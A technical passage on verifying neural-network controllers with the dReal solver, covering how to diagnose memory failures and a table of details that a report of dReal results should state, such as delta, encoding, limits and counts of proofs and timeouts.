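The formula is the first thing to inspect, because the boxes take little space. With 194 variables and two 8-byte bounds per variable, a box needs about 3 kilobytes. A search that follows one branch at a time keeps at most one waiting box for each split on that branch, and even 10,000 boxes would take about 31 megabytes.

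To diagnose a memory failure, one can count the activations and weights in the fully written-out formula, then run the query with the trivial threshold while watching memory use. If memory still fills up, building or evaluating the formula is the cause. Giving one hidden layer its own variables, or removing an output activation that doesn't affect the sign, shortens the formula. Putting the alternatives in separate files also helps if only some of them contain derivatives. Dividing the input box doesn't help, because the query for each cell contains the same network. Allowing more time or changing δ doesn't help either.

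If memory fills only in the run with the real threshold, a run with `--jobs 1` can test whether parallelism is the cause, because parallel workers may each keep their own copy of the data. The cause can remain unclear even after these tests. Formula length alone does not explain why dReal ran out of memory on the unicycle.

### What a report of a dReal result must state

| Information | Why readers need it |
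|---|---|
| Number and ranges of the inputs | They determine the search box and the inputs that the proof covers |
| Hidden layers, widths and activation functions | Total neuron counts hide the effect of depth |
| Encoding: hidden variables or substitution, the formula for tanh or sigmoid, any added bounds | It affects the run time and the slack behind a delta-sat answer |
| δ | It determines how far a delta-sat answer may be from a real violation |
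| Excluded regions and relaxed conditions | An unsat answer proves nothing about them |
| Time and memory limits | A timeout after a minute is much weaker evidence than one after 12 hours |
| Processor, memory, number of parallel jobs, and whether times are elapsed or summed | Run times are not comparable without them |
| Number of trained networks and solver seeds | A single run may be unusually fast or slow |
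| Counts of proofs, confirmed violations, unconfirmed delta-sat answers, timeouts and memory failures | Successes alone do not show how often the method works |

The report should include the query files and the dReal version so that others can repeat the run and check the encoding. Zufferey's slides show that a query file can set δ with the line `(set-option :precision 0.1)`, which keeps the value with the formula.

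Results without a proof need their own label. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) marks the systems for which the only evidence is either simulated trajectories or a numerical search for violations.

A report should list run times for finished and unfinished runs separately. For example, "The property was proved for two of four networks, in 989 seconds on average, and the other two runs were stopped after one hour" is more useful for planning than an average of 989 seconds alone. With more runs, the median and the slowest time help show whether a high average comes from a few difficult queries.
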